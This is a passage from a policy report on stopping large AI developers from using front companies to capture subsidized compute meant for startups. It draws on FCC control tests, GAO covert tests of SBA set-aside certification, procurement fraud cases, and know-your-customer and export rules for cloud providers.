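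Now suppose the cloud company has also lent the startup $40 million, due in two years, and can veto other borrowing. The startup earns $3 million a year. Its weights cannot leave the cloud company's servers. For 30 days before the loan is due, the founders can sell to the cloud company for a guaranteed profit, and the cloud company can block any other sale. These terms closely resemble DISH's original ones, and the startup should not qualify.

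The investor owns 30% in both versions, so a 50% ownership test would give the same result and the register entry would be identical. Only the contracts distinguish them. If the investor in the second version agreed to drop its veto over borrowing but the other terms stayed in place, officials should still be doubtful about who controls the company, because a lender is unlikely to provide $40 million to a company that cannot move or sell its model.

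#### A university spin-out

A professor and eleven former students form a company to develop a model for materials research. The university owns 20% of the company and licenses a patent to it. A public grant and a small venture fund finance it, the founders direct the training, and the company owns the weights. The university may use the model for teaching and research. Nothing here suggests outside control, and a university that keeps research rights is not taking compute away from newcomers the way a large developer would.

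A careless attribution rule could still exclude this company. If the program counted the staff of every organization where a director works, it would include thousands of university employees. The FCC counts another organization's revenue only if the director controls that organization, so a professor's university would rarely count.

The terms of the professor's laboratory funding are a bigger concern. Suppose a large AI developer gives the laboratory $5 million a year for an exclusive license to models that result from its work, and the contract also covers the spin-out. The developer would own no shares in the spin-out, so it would not appear in a list of shareholders. But it would get the weights, and the spin-out could not sell its model to anyone else. Officials would find this only if they asked about agreements that affect the model as well as agreements with owners.

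The professor might also apply for academic compute through the laboratory. If the same people would direct both projects, the program should treat the two applicants as having one controller and decide which application to consider. If the laboratory and the company have separate teams and aims, two awards may be justified, but the program should state that exception in its published rules.

#### A shell with nominee directors

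A nominee director holds the position in name and follows someone else's instructions. Suppose a six-week-old company has two directors supplied by a firm that sets up companies. Both have verified their identities. One owns all the shares, and the application lists no investors or agreements. On ownership alone, this is the best of the three applicants, since no large company appears anywhere.

The answers to the four questions, however, leave it unclear who controls the company. The owner describes the company's $400,000 in the bank as a loan from a friend but has no loan agreement. Neither director can say who chose the model's design or who will approve the first training run. A consultant will do the technical work under a contract that does not specify who keeps the weights.

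Officials may never discover who is behind this company, and they do not have to. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2022 that applicants bore the burden of proving that they were independent small businesses. A compute program's rules should place the same burden on its applicants. Officials could then reject the shell because its directors have not shown who pays or who directs the work, without accusing any particular company of controlling it.

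This case also shows the main limit of the FCC's method, which is that it relies on applicants to disclose their agreements. DISH and its partners submitted their contracts, and the dispute was over what the terms meant. A dishonest controller would hide the important agreement and coach the directors to give better answers. A signature under penalty of perjury makes that riskier, but the controller may not be the one who signs. To catch a well-prepared shell, officials need evidence that its directors cannot easily fabricate, such as payroll records or a visit to the people who are supposed to be doing the training.

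## Checking that an applicant is a working business: evidence from procurement fraud

Payroll records are hard to fabricate only if they come from someone other than the applicant. In 2009, federal investigators forged payroll records and matching bank statements for a fictitious American company. They claimed it had two employees and an office at the address of the Alamo, the historic landmark in Texas. The Small Business Administration certified the company for government contracts reserved for firms in poor areas.

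The investigators worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. They were testing contract set-asides, which work much like a newcomer quota. In a set-aside, a federal agency lets only a favored class of firms bid or, for smaller contracts, negotiates with one such firm without competition. The class may be firms in poor areas (the HUBZone program), firms whose owners the SBA considers socially and economically disadvantaged (the 8(a) program), or firms owned and run by veterans with a service-related disability. In fiscal year 2008, agencies awarded $15.2 billion in 8(a) contracts alone, according to GAO's *8(a) Program* (2010).

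An ineligible company can get such a contract by naming a veteran or other eligible person, on paper only, as its majority shareholder. It can give a false address to qualify as local. It can also use a real small firm as a pass-through. The rules try to prevent pass-throughs by requiring the winner to do a minimum share of the work with its own employees, such as half the labor cost of a service contract.

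### Sixteen invented companies

In four rounds of tests, GAO applied on behalf of sixteen invented companies. The SBA certified eight.

| GAO report | Program | Invented firms certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | HUBZone | 4 of 4 | As little as 2 weeks |
| 2010 | HUBZone | 3 of 4 | 7 to 14 months |
| 2010 | 8(a) | 1 of 4 | 5 months |
| 2021 | 8(a), firms claiming ties to an Indian tribe | 0 of 4 | – |

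In the first round, GAO used addresses such as a Starbucks and rented mailboxes, according to Entrepreneur's *Fraud Rattles SBA Program*. The SBA responded by asking for far more paperwork. GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2010) describes the next round, in which SBA staff asked for leases, utility bills, birth certificates, three years of tax returns and payroll records, and GAO forged them. Besides the company at the Alamo, one gave a storage unit in Florida as its office and another gave a Texas city hall. A simple internet search would have exposed all three. The fourth company failed only because the SBA kept losing its documents and GAO gave up. The extra paperwork added at least six months to the wait and exposed none of the fake companies.

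The 8(a) result looks better because GAO had built a disqualifying problem into three of the four applications, such as an owner with too much wealth. SBA staff checked for these problems thoroughly, even noticing that one owner had undervalued a sports car. But they approved the fourth application, which described an eligible company, although everything in it was false. The staff were good at judging whether an applicant's story met the rules, but not whether it was true.

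The SBA also requested the applicants' tax records directly from the tax authority. This should have been a strong check, but GAO had filed tax returns for its imaginary owners and reported losses to keep the tax bill low. A compute program would have the same problem, since a young AI company that loses money looks normal. SBA staff noticed that two of the fake companies shared home and business addresses. They asked one owner about it but certified the other's company without asking. They never asked to meet anyone in person.

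In the last round, GAO's companies claimed ties to tribes that did not exist. GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2021) found that SBA staff took steps to verify all four tribes, and Nextgov's *GAO uses uses covert testing scheme to assess SBA screening processes* (2022) reported that the agency denied all four applications. The federal government publishes a list of the tribes it recognizes, and applicants can't add names to it. Nobody keeps a list of genuine AI startups, but a program can check parts of an application with a source the applicant doesn't control, for example by asking a university whether it employed the chief scientist. Sixteen tests are too few to estimate how often fake applicants get through, and GAO calls its 2021 tests only illustrative.

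### What investigators learned by asking

GAO's *Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Program* (2009) describes ten firms that received about $100 million in veterans' contracts through fraud or abuse. The 8(a) report describes another fourteen ineligible firms that received $325 million. GAO chose most of these cases because of allegations or warning signs, so the cases show how firms cheat but not how common cheating is.

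Several of the veterans had little to do with the companies they supposedly ran. One owned and managed a restaurant more than 80 miles away. Another was an IT specialist who worked from home on other jobs and drew no salary from the construction company. A third worked three days a week at his brother's bar in Illinois, 1,800 miles from the army base in California where his company was servicing septic tanks.

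Many of these people told the truth when asked. A janitorial firm with three employees had won 21 contracts in nine states. Its owner told GAO that the firm looked for reserved contracts, found a subcontractor to do the work and took over part of the subcontractor's payroll to satisfy the minimum-work rule. Employees of a European company with almost $12 billion in revenue cleaned a veterans' hospital under one of these contracts. The owner of a furniture supplier admitted to having no experience in the furniture business. Applicants who expect an interview will prepare better answers, but interviews take little effort and these programs rarely used them.

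The janitorial firm also shows that a genuine payroll can mislead, because the people on it may really work for someone else. Comparing payrolls across companies can reveal shared staff that an official looking at one company at a time could easily miss. In Weirton, West Virginia, a construction company had to leave the 8(a) program in 2001, when its eligibility ran out. Three successor companies then won $70.8 million in 8(a) contracts. GAO compared the wage statements of all four companies and found that 82 people drew pay from at least two of them in 2006, and 37 people drew pay from all four in 2007.

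Site visits work best unannounced. GAO planned a surprise visit to Fort Irwin, a base in California, but a contracting officer there warned the septic-tank company. When the investigators arrived, the owner had come from Illinois to greet them, and a truck with the company's logo stood in plain view. The truck's registration had been transferred to the company that same day, and the portable toilets still had another company's name and phone number on them.

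Officials sometimes approve applicants they have reason to doubt. At MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, contracting staff approved an award to a furniture supplier even though they knew it would probably not do most of the work. Their director told GAO that an estimated 90% of veterans' contracts were pass-throughs. That figure is one person's guess, but an official who believes pass-throughs are that common is unlikely to object to another. Other officials are corrupt. Holland & Knight (2025) describe a contracting officer at the US foreign aid agency who took cash, luxury goods and jobs for relatives, and steered more than $550 million in contracts to the people who provided them. Because officials may tolerate pass-throughs or take bribes, a compute program should not leave the checks entirely to the team that selects recipients.

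### From self-certification to certification

When GAO studied the veterans' program in 2009, a firm could declare itself eligible. The only government-wide safeguard was a protest by a rival bidder. Protests had exposed four of the ten firms GAO examined, but agencies could let such firms finish their contracts, and none of the four lost the right to bid on other work. Protests also depend on rivals finding out who won, so they would not protect a compute program that keeps its recipients secret.

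Replacing self-certification took more than fourteen years. In 2010, Congress first required the Department of Veterans Affairs to check firms more thoroughly. In April 2012, 60% of the firms on the department's list had still not gone through the stricter process, according to GAO's follow-up report, *Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Program*. The SBA took over certification for all agencies in January 2023, a change Pillsbury (2022) explained in advance. Since January 2024, a firm has needed SBA certification to compete for veterans' set-asides, according to *SBA Announces Final Rule Eliminating Self-Certification for SDVOSBs* (Mocho, Nagel and colleagues, 2024).

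The SBA later extended the requirement to other contracts that agencies count toward their targets for veteran-owned firms. It estimated in *Eliminating Self-Certification for Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Businesses* (Federal Register, 2024) that up to 20,408 self-certified firms might apply, and that each would spend two hours and $250.96 on the form. The wait was probably a greater burden than the form. The SBA (2026) says it cleared a backlog of 2,700 applications in November 2025, and blames the previous administration for moving staff to the 8(a) program.

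A two-hour form takes a front company no more time than it takes an honest firm. Certification improves on self-certification only if officials use it to check applicants' claims.

### Broadway and Cornerstone

Broadway Electric and Cornerstone Contracting obtained reserved contracts through other firms from about April 2017 to May 2025, continuing for more than a year after certification became mandatory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Contractor and Executives to Pay $21.3M to Resolve Fraud Scheme* (2026), the two companies, their chief executive John Oehler and president Christian Blake agreed to pay $21.3 million. The settlement resolved allegations under the False Claims Act, the law used against Mario Gabelli. Unlike Gabelli, who admitted no wrongdoing, these defendants accepted responsibility for a detailed list of facts.

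Broadway and Cornerstone looked for suitable contracts, then wrote and priced the bids in the names of small firms. They arranged the bonding (a financial guarantee that the work will be finished), chose the subcontractors, and controlled most of the work and the money, including the payroll. Their staff wrote to federal agencies from the small firms' email domains and signed on the firms' behalf. In return, each small firm got a fixed payment, typically 1% to 3% of the contract's value, regardless of how much work it did. At least one veteran raised concerns that this broke the rules, but the companies made no significant changes.

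An official could have confirmed a veteran's identity, disability and shareholding without learning any of this. Two whistleblowers, an Air Force veteran and an executive at a veteran-owned firm, brought the case and will receive $3,674,250, about 17% of the settlement. The SBA's general counsel credited "enhanced efforts" by the current administration, but the case number shows that the lawsuit dates from 2023. The scheme therefore continued for more than a year after the suit was filed.

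The payments give a rough price for borrowing a name. At 1% to 3% of their value, a startup that won a million GPU-hours, worth $2.74 million, would hand them over for between $27,000 and $82,000. If a controller paid that instead of the $300,000 that the running example assumed for building a front, the program would have to catch 71% to 73% of false applicants to make cheating unprofitable, up from 65%. A healthy startup would probably charge more than 3%, because it could use the hours itself, but a failing one might not.

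American prosecutors had to treat this arrangement as a series of false claims, but South Africa has a specific law against it. Its Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act, as amended in 2013, makes it a crime to knowingly engage in a "fronting practice", defined as conduct that undermines the Act's aims. The definition includes appointing black people to a company and then keeping them from taking a substantial part in its core activities. It also includes deals that give black people a smaller share of the economic benefits than the legal documents specify, and some agreements with a company that is unlikely to have the resources to stay in business.

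This definition depends on who does the work and who benefits, so it would cover an arrangement like Broadway's even if every form were accurate. A compute program's award agreement could similarly define fronting as any arrangement in which the recipient does not direct the training or does not get the main benefit of the trained model. That would also cover the investor, described earlier, that never uses the subsidized chips but takes the model they produce.

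### The 8(a) review of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the SBA ordered all 4,300 firms in the 8(a) program to submit three years of records. Washington Technology's *SBA suspends 1,000 8(a) contractors for missing data submission deadline* (2026) lists some of the records required, including bank statements, general ledgers, payroll registers, subcontracts and employment records. The list was sensible, since similar documents had exposed the companies in Weirton. In January, the SBA suspended 1,091 firms, a quarter of the program, for not complying. Ward & Berry's *What 8(a) Firms Need to Know About the SBA's Recent Suspension Notices* points out that the first notices came two days after the deadline, too soon for anyone to have reviewed the files. Ward & Berry is a law firm that advises contractors, but its point about the timing is hard to dispute.

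In March, the SBA began terminating 628 of the suspended firms for not producing their records. Its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, spoke of "removing every fraudulent participant", according to the SBA. A firm that withholds its records may well be hiding something, but it may also have closed or decided that the program was no longer worth the trouble. Wiley's *Sweeping 8(a) Audits Raise Enforcement Risks for Contractors* (2026) notes that some of the firms suspended in January had filed a day late or had problems with the SBA's website. SmallGovCon (2026) lists five firms whose suspensions the SBA lifted in April after they appealed, and says there were others.

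The agency had firmer grounds against 154 firms in the Washington area that exceeded the program's limits on wealth or income. They had received about $1.3 billion in contracts. The SBA (2026) says that officials kept one of these firms in the program even though statements it submitted in 2021 showed that it was over the asset limit. Officials already had the evidence they needed in that case. But exceeding the limits doesn't show that someone other than the owner controlled a firm.

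The government has also been reviewing the contracts themselves. In June 2025, the SBA began investigating fifteen years of large and limited-competition 8(a) contracts, and Wiley mentions a separate line-by-line review by the Department of War of awards over $20 million. On October 21, 2026, the SBA and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a further audit of contracts held by 689 of the suspended firms. According to Wiley, these contracts have a combined ceiling of about $5.5 billion, which is the most the government could spend on them. Nobody has shown how much of that involves fraud. An earlier GSA claim of $13 billion in fraud should be treated with similar caution. Wakeman (2026), in *GSA's $13 billion fraud claim relies on cases predating task force*, found that the settlements GSA cited added up to $117 million, less than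 1% of that sum.

Suspending a firm before proving wrongdoing can also lead to lawsuits. In October, ATI Government Solutions sued the SBA, alleging that the agency had suspended it solely because of an activist's edited videos (Kovar, 2026, *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of 'Brazen Abuse'*).

### An application check for compute

A compute program could turn this record into six steps.

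1. **Registration.** Officials look the company up in the official register and search for its address online. This takes minutes and would have caught the company at the Alamo.
2. **Tax and payroll.** With the applicant's consent, officials get the records directly from the tax authority. They look for wages and payroll taxes over many months, because those cost real money. A return that shows only losses costs almost nothing to produce.
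3. **Technical staff.** The applicant names the people who will run the training and says how much of their time they will spend on it. Officials contact some of them through a university, a former employer or another channel that the applicant did not supply, and ask who else employs them.
4. **Visit.** Officials go to the office with little or no notice. If the team works remotely, they hold a video call at short notice and ask the engineers to open their code and the logs of an earlier training run.
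5. **Interview.** Someone who has trained models asks the technical lead what the team has already tried, why it needs this many hours and what it would do with half as many. A second engineer answers the same questions separately.
6. **Links.** Software compares the addresses, directors, bank accounts, staff and wording of all applications, including those from earlier rounds.

A link between two applicants justifies questions but not rejection. Dozens of honest startups may share one accelerator's address, and two applications may contain the same paragraphs because the same consultant wrote them. Officials should question both applicants, which the SBA failed to do with GAO's two fake applicants.

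A consultant's involvement is weak evidence of whether an application is good or bad. GAO paid almost $4,000 to a company that sold help with 8(a) applications. The company said GAO's application was as "good as any it had ever seen" and missed every problem GAO had planted in it.

The evidence from procurement applies well to checking whether an applicant is a working business, because offices, wages and staff are much the same in any industry. It applies less well to pass-throughs, because a large developer can use a startup's GPU-hours from anywhere, while a large contractor that does a small firm's work has to send people and trucks to a place where an inspector can see them. The program therefore also has to monitor how the GPU-hours are used after the award.

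### False alarms

Suppose 1,000 companies apply, 3% of them are false, and a test catches 80% of false applicants but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The test will flag 24 of the 30 false applicants and about 49 of the 970 honest ones, so about two out of three flagged applicants will be honest.

A flag should therefore lead to a closer look. If the program interviews the 73 flagged applicants, and the interview is as accurate as the first test but makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag 19 of the 24 false applicants and two or three of the 49 honest ones. The program can then reject about 22 applicants and be right nearly nine times out of ten. But it will let 11 false applicants through instead of 6, so its detection rate will fall from 80% to 64%, just under the 65% it needs to make a $300,000 front unprofitable. In practice, the two tests' mistakes would overlap, since a controller who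 can forge a convincing payroll can probably also coach an engineer for the interview.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of applicants that are false. If that share were 10%, the first test would produce 80 correct flags and 45 false alarms. Nobody knows the share for compute programs, and GAO did not try to estimate it for the procurement programs. In its 2021 report, GAO compared the tribal ties claimed by 122 certified firms with official lists and found one false claim. That is under 1%, but it covers only a claim that anyone can look up.

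The same arithmetic applies to the 8(a) suspensions. If 3% of the 4,300 firms were fronts, there would be 129 fronts. Even if the SBA had suspended all 129, 88% of the 1,091 suspended firms would not have been fronts.

### Delay, and checks that rise with the award

The checks hurt honest applicants mainly by delaying them. During the seven months that GAO's HUBZone companies waited, a startup that spends $200,000 a month would use up $1.4 million, about half the value of a full award of a million hours. A front with a rich parent can wait much more easily, so a slow check may drive out honest applicants and leave the fronts. Changing the rules midway has a similar effect. The SBA recently redefined eligibility for the 8(a) program, and some firms with pending applications may scrap them and start over, according to Law360's *New SBA Rule May Send Applicants Back To Square One*.

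The imaginary program could limit the delay by checking small awards lightly. The limits and times in this table are only suggestions.

| Award | Value at $2.74 an hour | Checks before release | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | Up to $55,000 | Registration and links, plus all six steps for one applicant in twenty, chosen at random | 1 week |
| 20,000 to 200,000 | Up to $548,000 | Also tax and payroll records, named staff and an interview | 3 weeks |
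| 200,000 to 1 million | Up to $2.74 million | Also a visit and a review of the contracts that determine control | 6 weeks |

The average British request of 335,000 hours would fall in the top group, so this scale would save officials little work if most applicants wanted that much. Officials could save time by visiting only the applicants that reviewers would otherwise fund. A program with 50 full awards would then need perhaps 60 visits, even if 1,000 companies applied.

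Lighter checks on small awards also encourage applicants to split large requests. A controller who wanted a million hours could apply for 20,000 under each of fifty names. The search for links therefore has to cover awards of every size, and a company's earlier awards should count toward the total that determines its checks. The random full checks also help, because if the program chooses one in twenty applications, the chance that all fifty names avoid a full check is about 8%.

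A program could also give each likely winner its first 20,000 hours as soon as it passes the one-week check. Honest startups could begin work while officials finished the remaining checks, and if a winner turned out to be a front, the program would have lost $55,000 of compute instead of $2.74 million.

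## Customer checks when the customer may be a front

A startup that wins subsidized compute usually has to open an account with the company that runs the chips. That company wants to be paid and could break export law by serving the wrong customer, so it has its own reasons to find out who the startup is, usually through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A large American developer posing as a startup might pass this check easily, because most providers would gladly sell to that developer at full price.

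### From bank accounts to GPU accounts

Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks on AI compute in 2023. Later that year, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out how the US government could require them.

The proposed checks are adapted from banking. A provider would first collect the customer's registered name, proof of incorporation, address, tax number and list of directors, and verify them against government registers. It would then ask for the names, dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would use this information to assess the risk. Warning signs include a name on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute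 than the best current models need. Once the account was open, the provider would monitor it for unexpected growth or a change of purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government.

Most of these checks require no access to the customer's code or data, because providers already count chip-hours for billing. The customer's stated purpose is harder to verify. Training a model and running one both take a lot of compute, so to tell them apart, Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants its chips networked.

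Egan and Heim would require customer checks only for customers whose total compute reaches a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The provider would get warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect few borderline cases because most customers use far less compute than the threshold or far more.

Banks have a mixed record with such controls. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers then began splitting cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice that is the model for compute structuring. Even rich banks with decades of experience still fail. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* describes Bank of America's $1.2 billion deal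 with the US Treasury over money-laundering controls as a warning to firms that rely on monitoring software without giving their own investigators enough power. A cloud provider starting from nothing would probably do worse at first.

Egan and Heim also hoped that the US ownership register would help expose shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it. A provider would therefore have to ask the customer directly who owns it. The customer should have the answer ready, because banks ask the same question when a company opens an account.

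### What American law requires

The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), issued that January, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners before opening an account, even for a free trial. Providers would also have kept records of customers' addresses, payment sources and the IP addresses they logged in from. An account would have been exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A Delaware company with a 30% foreign owner would therefore have been covered, as long as the provider discovered that owner.

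Providers would also have had 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have had to estimate the number of operations and describe how the customer protected its weights. In one of the department's examples, a US company invests in a foreign startup partly through compute credits and has reason to believe that the startup will use them to train such a model. The rule would have covered this deal, so a provider couldn't have ignored compute just because the customer got it as credits. A public program should treat subsidized hours the same way.

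*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) said complaints were unlikely to derail the proposed rule, which officials hoped to finish by the end of that year. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, the one that called for reports on training runs. AGORA, a public database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version is publicly known. American providers therefore appear to have no general duty to verify who their customers are.

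Export law had a similar gap. It restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but not necessarily their rental. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that BIS, the export-control agency, has said in advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services. It cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced compute by about 60%.

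The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power it lacks. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to eeNews Europe, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July. The Senate version covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, so IAPS warns that a restricted customer could train its model on a managed platform instead. IAPS also says this version applies to companies located or headquartered in countries such as China and Russia. A front headquartered in Singapore might fall outside it. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

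BIS acted before Congress did, with a November rule on remote access that controls the chips instead of the rental of compute. The rule takes into account a customer's ultimate parent as well as the customer. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS counts linked data centers together, and that the rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

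A single false applicant with a hidden Chinese parent could put a data center in a public program over this limit. In the running example, a startup's award of a million GPU-hours would keep 114 H100s busy for a year, which is well below the limit. But if the startup used all its hours in one month, it would need about 1,370 chips at once, which is above the limit.

### False names in AI access and chip exports

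Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could often rent controlled chips legally under its own name. This may be one reason for the lack of documented fronts in compute rental. Better evidence of false identities comes from markets where sellers or governments had already barred some buyers.

Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models in China, reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather material for training their own models. The accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 each, so a single account could easily look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic said one intermediary network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

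This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors' conduct, and it concerns access to models, not compute. Opening thousands of accounts to chat with a model is also much easier than winning thousands of GPU awards. But the case shows that a provider checking accounts one at a time can miss a pattern that is obvious when it compares them.

In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, partly through a Florida company called Janford Realtor. The Justice Department said the company had never taken part in a real estate deal, despite its name. Prosecutors alleged that 400 A100 chips reached China before investigators disrupted two further shipments. A seller that asked why a real estate company needed AI chips would have had good reason to refuse. But prosecutors alleged that one of the four supplied chips through an Alabama electronics company,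 which would make the person best placed to ask part of the scheme. A compute program that leaves customer checks to a reseller runs the risk that the reseller is working with the front company.

### Exemptions for small customers

Customers in a newcomer quota each look too small to worry about. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while a full award in the running example is worth about 1.4 × 10^24. A controller would need fifteen awards to reach the GPT-4 level, which is the threshold under Egan and Heim's scheme, and eight to trigger the 50% warning. Even then, the provider would get the warning only if it knew that the eight accounts had the same controller. The program could give away all 50 million hours without triggering a full KYC check.

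Egan and Heim expect providers to notice large orders because customers have to negotiate with sales staff, who want to be sure of payment. A subsidy can weaken that protection. In Canada, startups pay first and are reimbursed, so a provider still cares whether they can pay. Britain gives startups free compute time, so nobody needs to check whether they can pay.

The Commerce Department's draft is stronger here than Egan and Heim's scheme because it has no exemption for small accounts. Its exemption for Americans is more of a problem for a newcomer quota. If a large American developer sets up an American front entity, every person involved may be a US person, and the provider can stop checking once it has confirmed this.

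The draft also defines a beneficial owner as an individual. If a startup belongs to a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, the provider may find nobody with a 25% stake and record only the chief executive as the person in control. That record would be accurate, but it would omit the fact that a company with 3,000 employees owned the startup. A compute program should therefore ask for the name of every company in the ownership chain as well as the people at the end of it.

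#### The low-volume exception for chip exports

The United States nearly gave every small buyer of chips its own allowance. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for chip exports to most of the world, with an exception for small amounts. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, exporters could have sent up to 26.9 million TPP a year to each final recipient, in any number of shipments.

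That is about 1,700 H100s. If they ran all year at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. The allowance was renewable, so a buyer could add another 1,700 chips the next January. Ten companies with one hidden controller could have received 17,000 in the first year.

The exception had safeguards. The recipient had to certify that it met the conditions and notify BIS when it reached the annual limit, and any shipment of at least 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, required advance notice, according to JD Supra. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* adds that the limit covered purchases from all exporters together and that shipments through distributors did not qualify. These conditions would have stopped a company from getting extra chips by using several sellers. They would have been much less effective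 against a controller with several companies, because each company would have certified and reported its own total. BIS could have combined the totals only if it knew which companies shared a controller.

Nobody knows how many buyers would have tried this. BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. A compute program that wants a similar allowance should apply it to the whole corporate group and require each applicant to name its affiliates. An applicant could still lie, but the program could then punish it for making a false statement.

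### When a government award replaces a customer check

ISED's guides describe no sanctions screening of an applicant's owners, so a provider cannot treat a Canadian award as proof of vetting. The award is decent evidence that a company exists and has a plausible project, but weak evidence of who owns or controls it.

The Commerce Department's draft could have made this mistake official by letting the Secretary of Commerce exempt a specific type of account from the identification rules after finding that such accounts were well protected against abuse. A compute agency might well have asked for this exemption to spare startups a second round of paperwork. The exemption would have made sense only if the agency did all the checks the provider would otherwise do, including checks for changes of ownership after the award.

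Officials can also rely too much on the provider. A startup might show them an AWS account and startup credits as proof that it is real. But AWS leaves the job of verifying the startup to the investor or accelerator that referred it, which may have wanted the startup to get the credits.

Shanghai's paperwork covers an applicant's largest shareholders and its usage logs, but the published duties don't require anyone to compare the shareholders with the people who log in to the chips. The British government both chooses the startups and supplies the machines, so there may be no commercial provider to make a second check. Its public offer doesn't specify who does the due diligence.

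### Resellers

Many customers rent compute through a reseller, so the company that runs the chips may know only the reseller's name. The Commerce Department's draft rule would have required American providers to make sure that each of their foreign resellers verified its own customers, and to certify this every year. A provider would also have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not fixed its failures.

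This would not catch a startup that secretly acts as a pass-through. The draft defines a reseller as someone with an account set up for resale, and a startup that hands its subsidized hours to a large developer would open an ordinary account. The services described earlier, which claimed to sell cheap model access bought with startup credits, worked in much the same way. Egan and Heim suggest that providers ask about any sublessors. This is worth doing even though a dishonest startup will say there are none, because a false answer in writing makes it easier to cancel the award, as with undeclared affiliates.

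Requiring resellers to give the chip operator the name and award number of each subsidized user would be better than excluding resellers entirely, as the low-volume exception excluded distributors. Small cloud companies often rent part of their capacity from other companies, and excluding them would send more of the subsidy to the largest providers.

### Who should check what

The agency, the provider and the reseller each see different evidence. An agency can read investment contracts, which a startup would be reluctant to show a cloud company that might also be a competitor. A provider can see who pays and who logs in. The table therefore assigns different checks to each of them.

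| Check | Agency | Provider that runs the chips | Reseller, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the company and its directors | Verifies before the award | Confirms that the account holder is the company that won | Verifies its customer and passes the name to the provider |
| Owners and control | Reads the contracts and lists owners and parent companies | Compares the list with what the customer says and reports differences | Reports any different owner or payer it learns of |
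| Sanctions and export controls | Screens all finalists | Screens again before giving access, and when owners or lists change | Screens too, and does not treat the award as clearance |
| Payment and logins | Tells the provider which people and locations to expect | Reports unexplained payers or login locations | Keeps the same records and gives them to the provider |
| Changes of ownership | Requires notice from the recipient within ten days and informs the provider | Asks the customer once a year | Passes on any notice within two days |

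The agency should send the provider a short record of what it checked, when, and what it found. An entry such as "owners not screened for sanctions" is more useful than a certificate marked "approved", because the provider can see what is left to do. The award agreement should also let the provider share its findings with the agency, since ordinary confidentiality terms might prevent that.

For example, suppose a provider notices that a large developer pays for the compute of a twelve-person startup in Leeds, and that most of the startup's logins come from the developer's office. The provider may see nothing wrong, because the developer is a legitimate customer. The agency would recognize a likely pass-through, but it can't see the payments or logins. Under the table's rules, the provider would have to report both, because neither matches what the agency told it to expect.

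This division still depends on the provider's willingness to report a paying customer. A provider loses revenue if the agency cancels an award, and gains nothing by finding a front. Egan and Heim recommend real penalties for deliberate non-compliance and rewards for employees who report it. A program can also remove a provider from its approved list, which would be a serious threat to a small provider that depends on subsidized customers but a minor one to the largest cloud companies.

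The agency also sees only the compute it gives away. A controller could combine one award with hours it buys elsewhere under another name, and dividing duties within a single program would not reveal this.

### Privacy, cost and exclusion

The checks described here collect home addresses, dates of birth and login records, and they may reveal a foreign startup's plans to another government. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Egan and Heim reply that their scheme relies on identity and billing data and does not use the customer's code or training data. This answers the concern about trade secrets well, but it does less for the owners' privacy, because several companies would hold their personal details.

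In a subsidy program, the agency could collect the sensitive documents once and give the provider only the names and the results of the checks. It is also fairer to ask a startup for more information than an ordinary customer, because the startup receives a subsidy. The American draft required providers to keep records for at least two years after an account closed but set no maximum. A program should set a maximum, perhaps tied to the last date on which it could reclaim an award.

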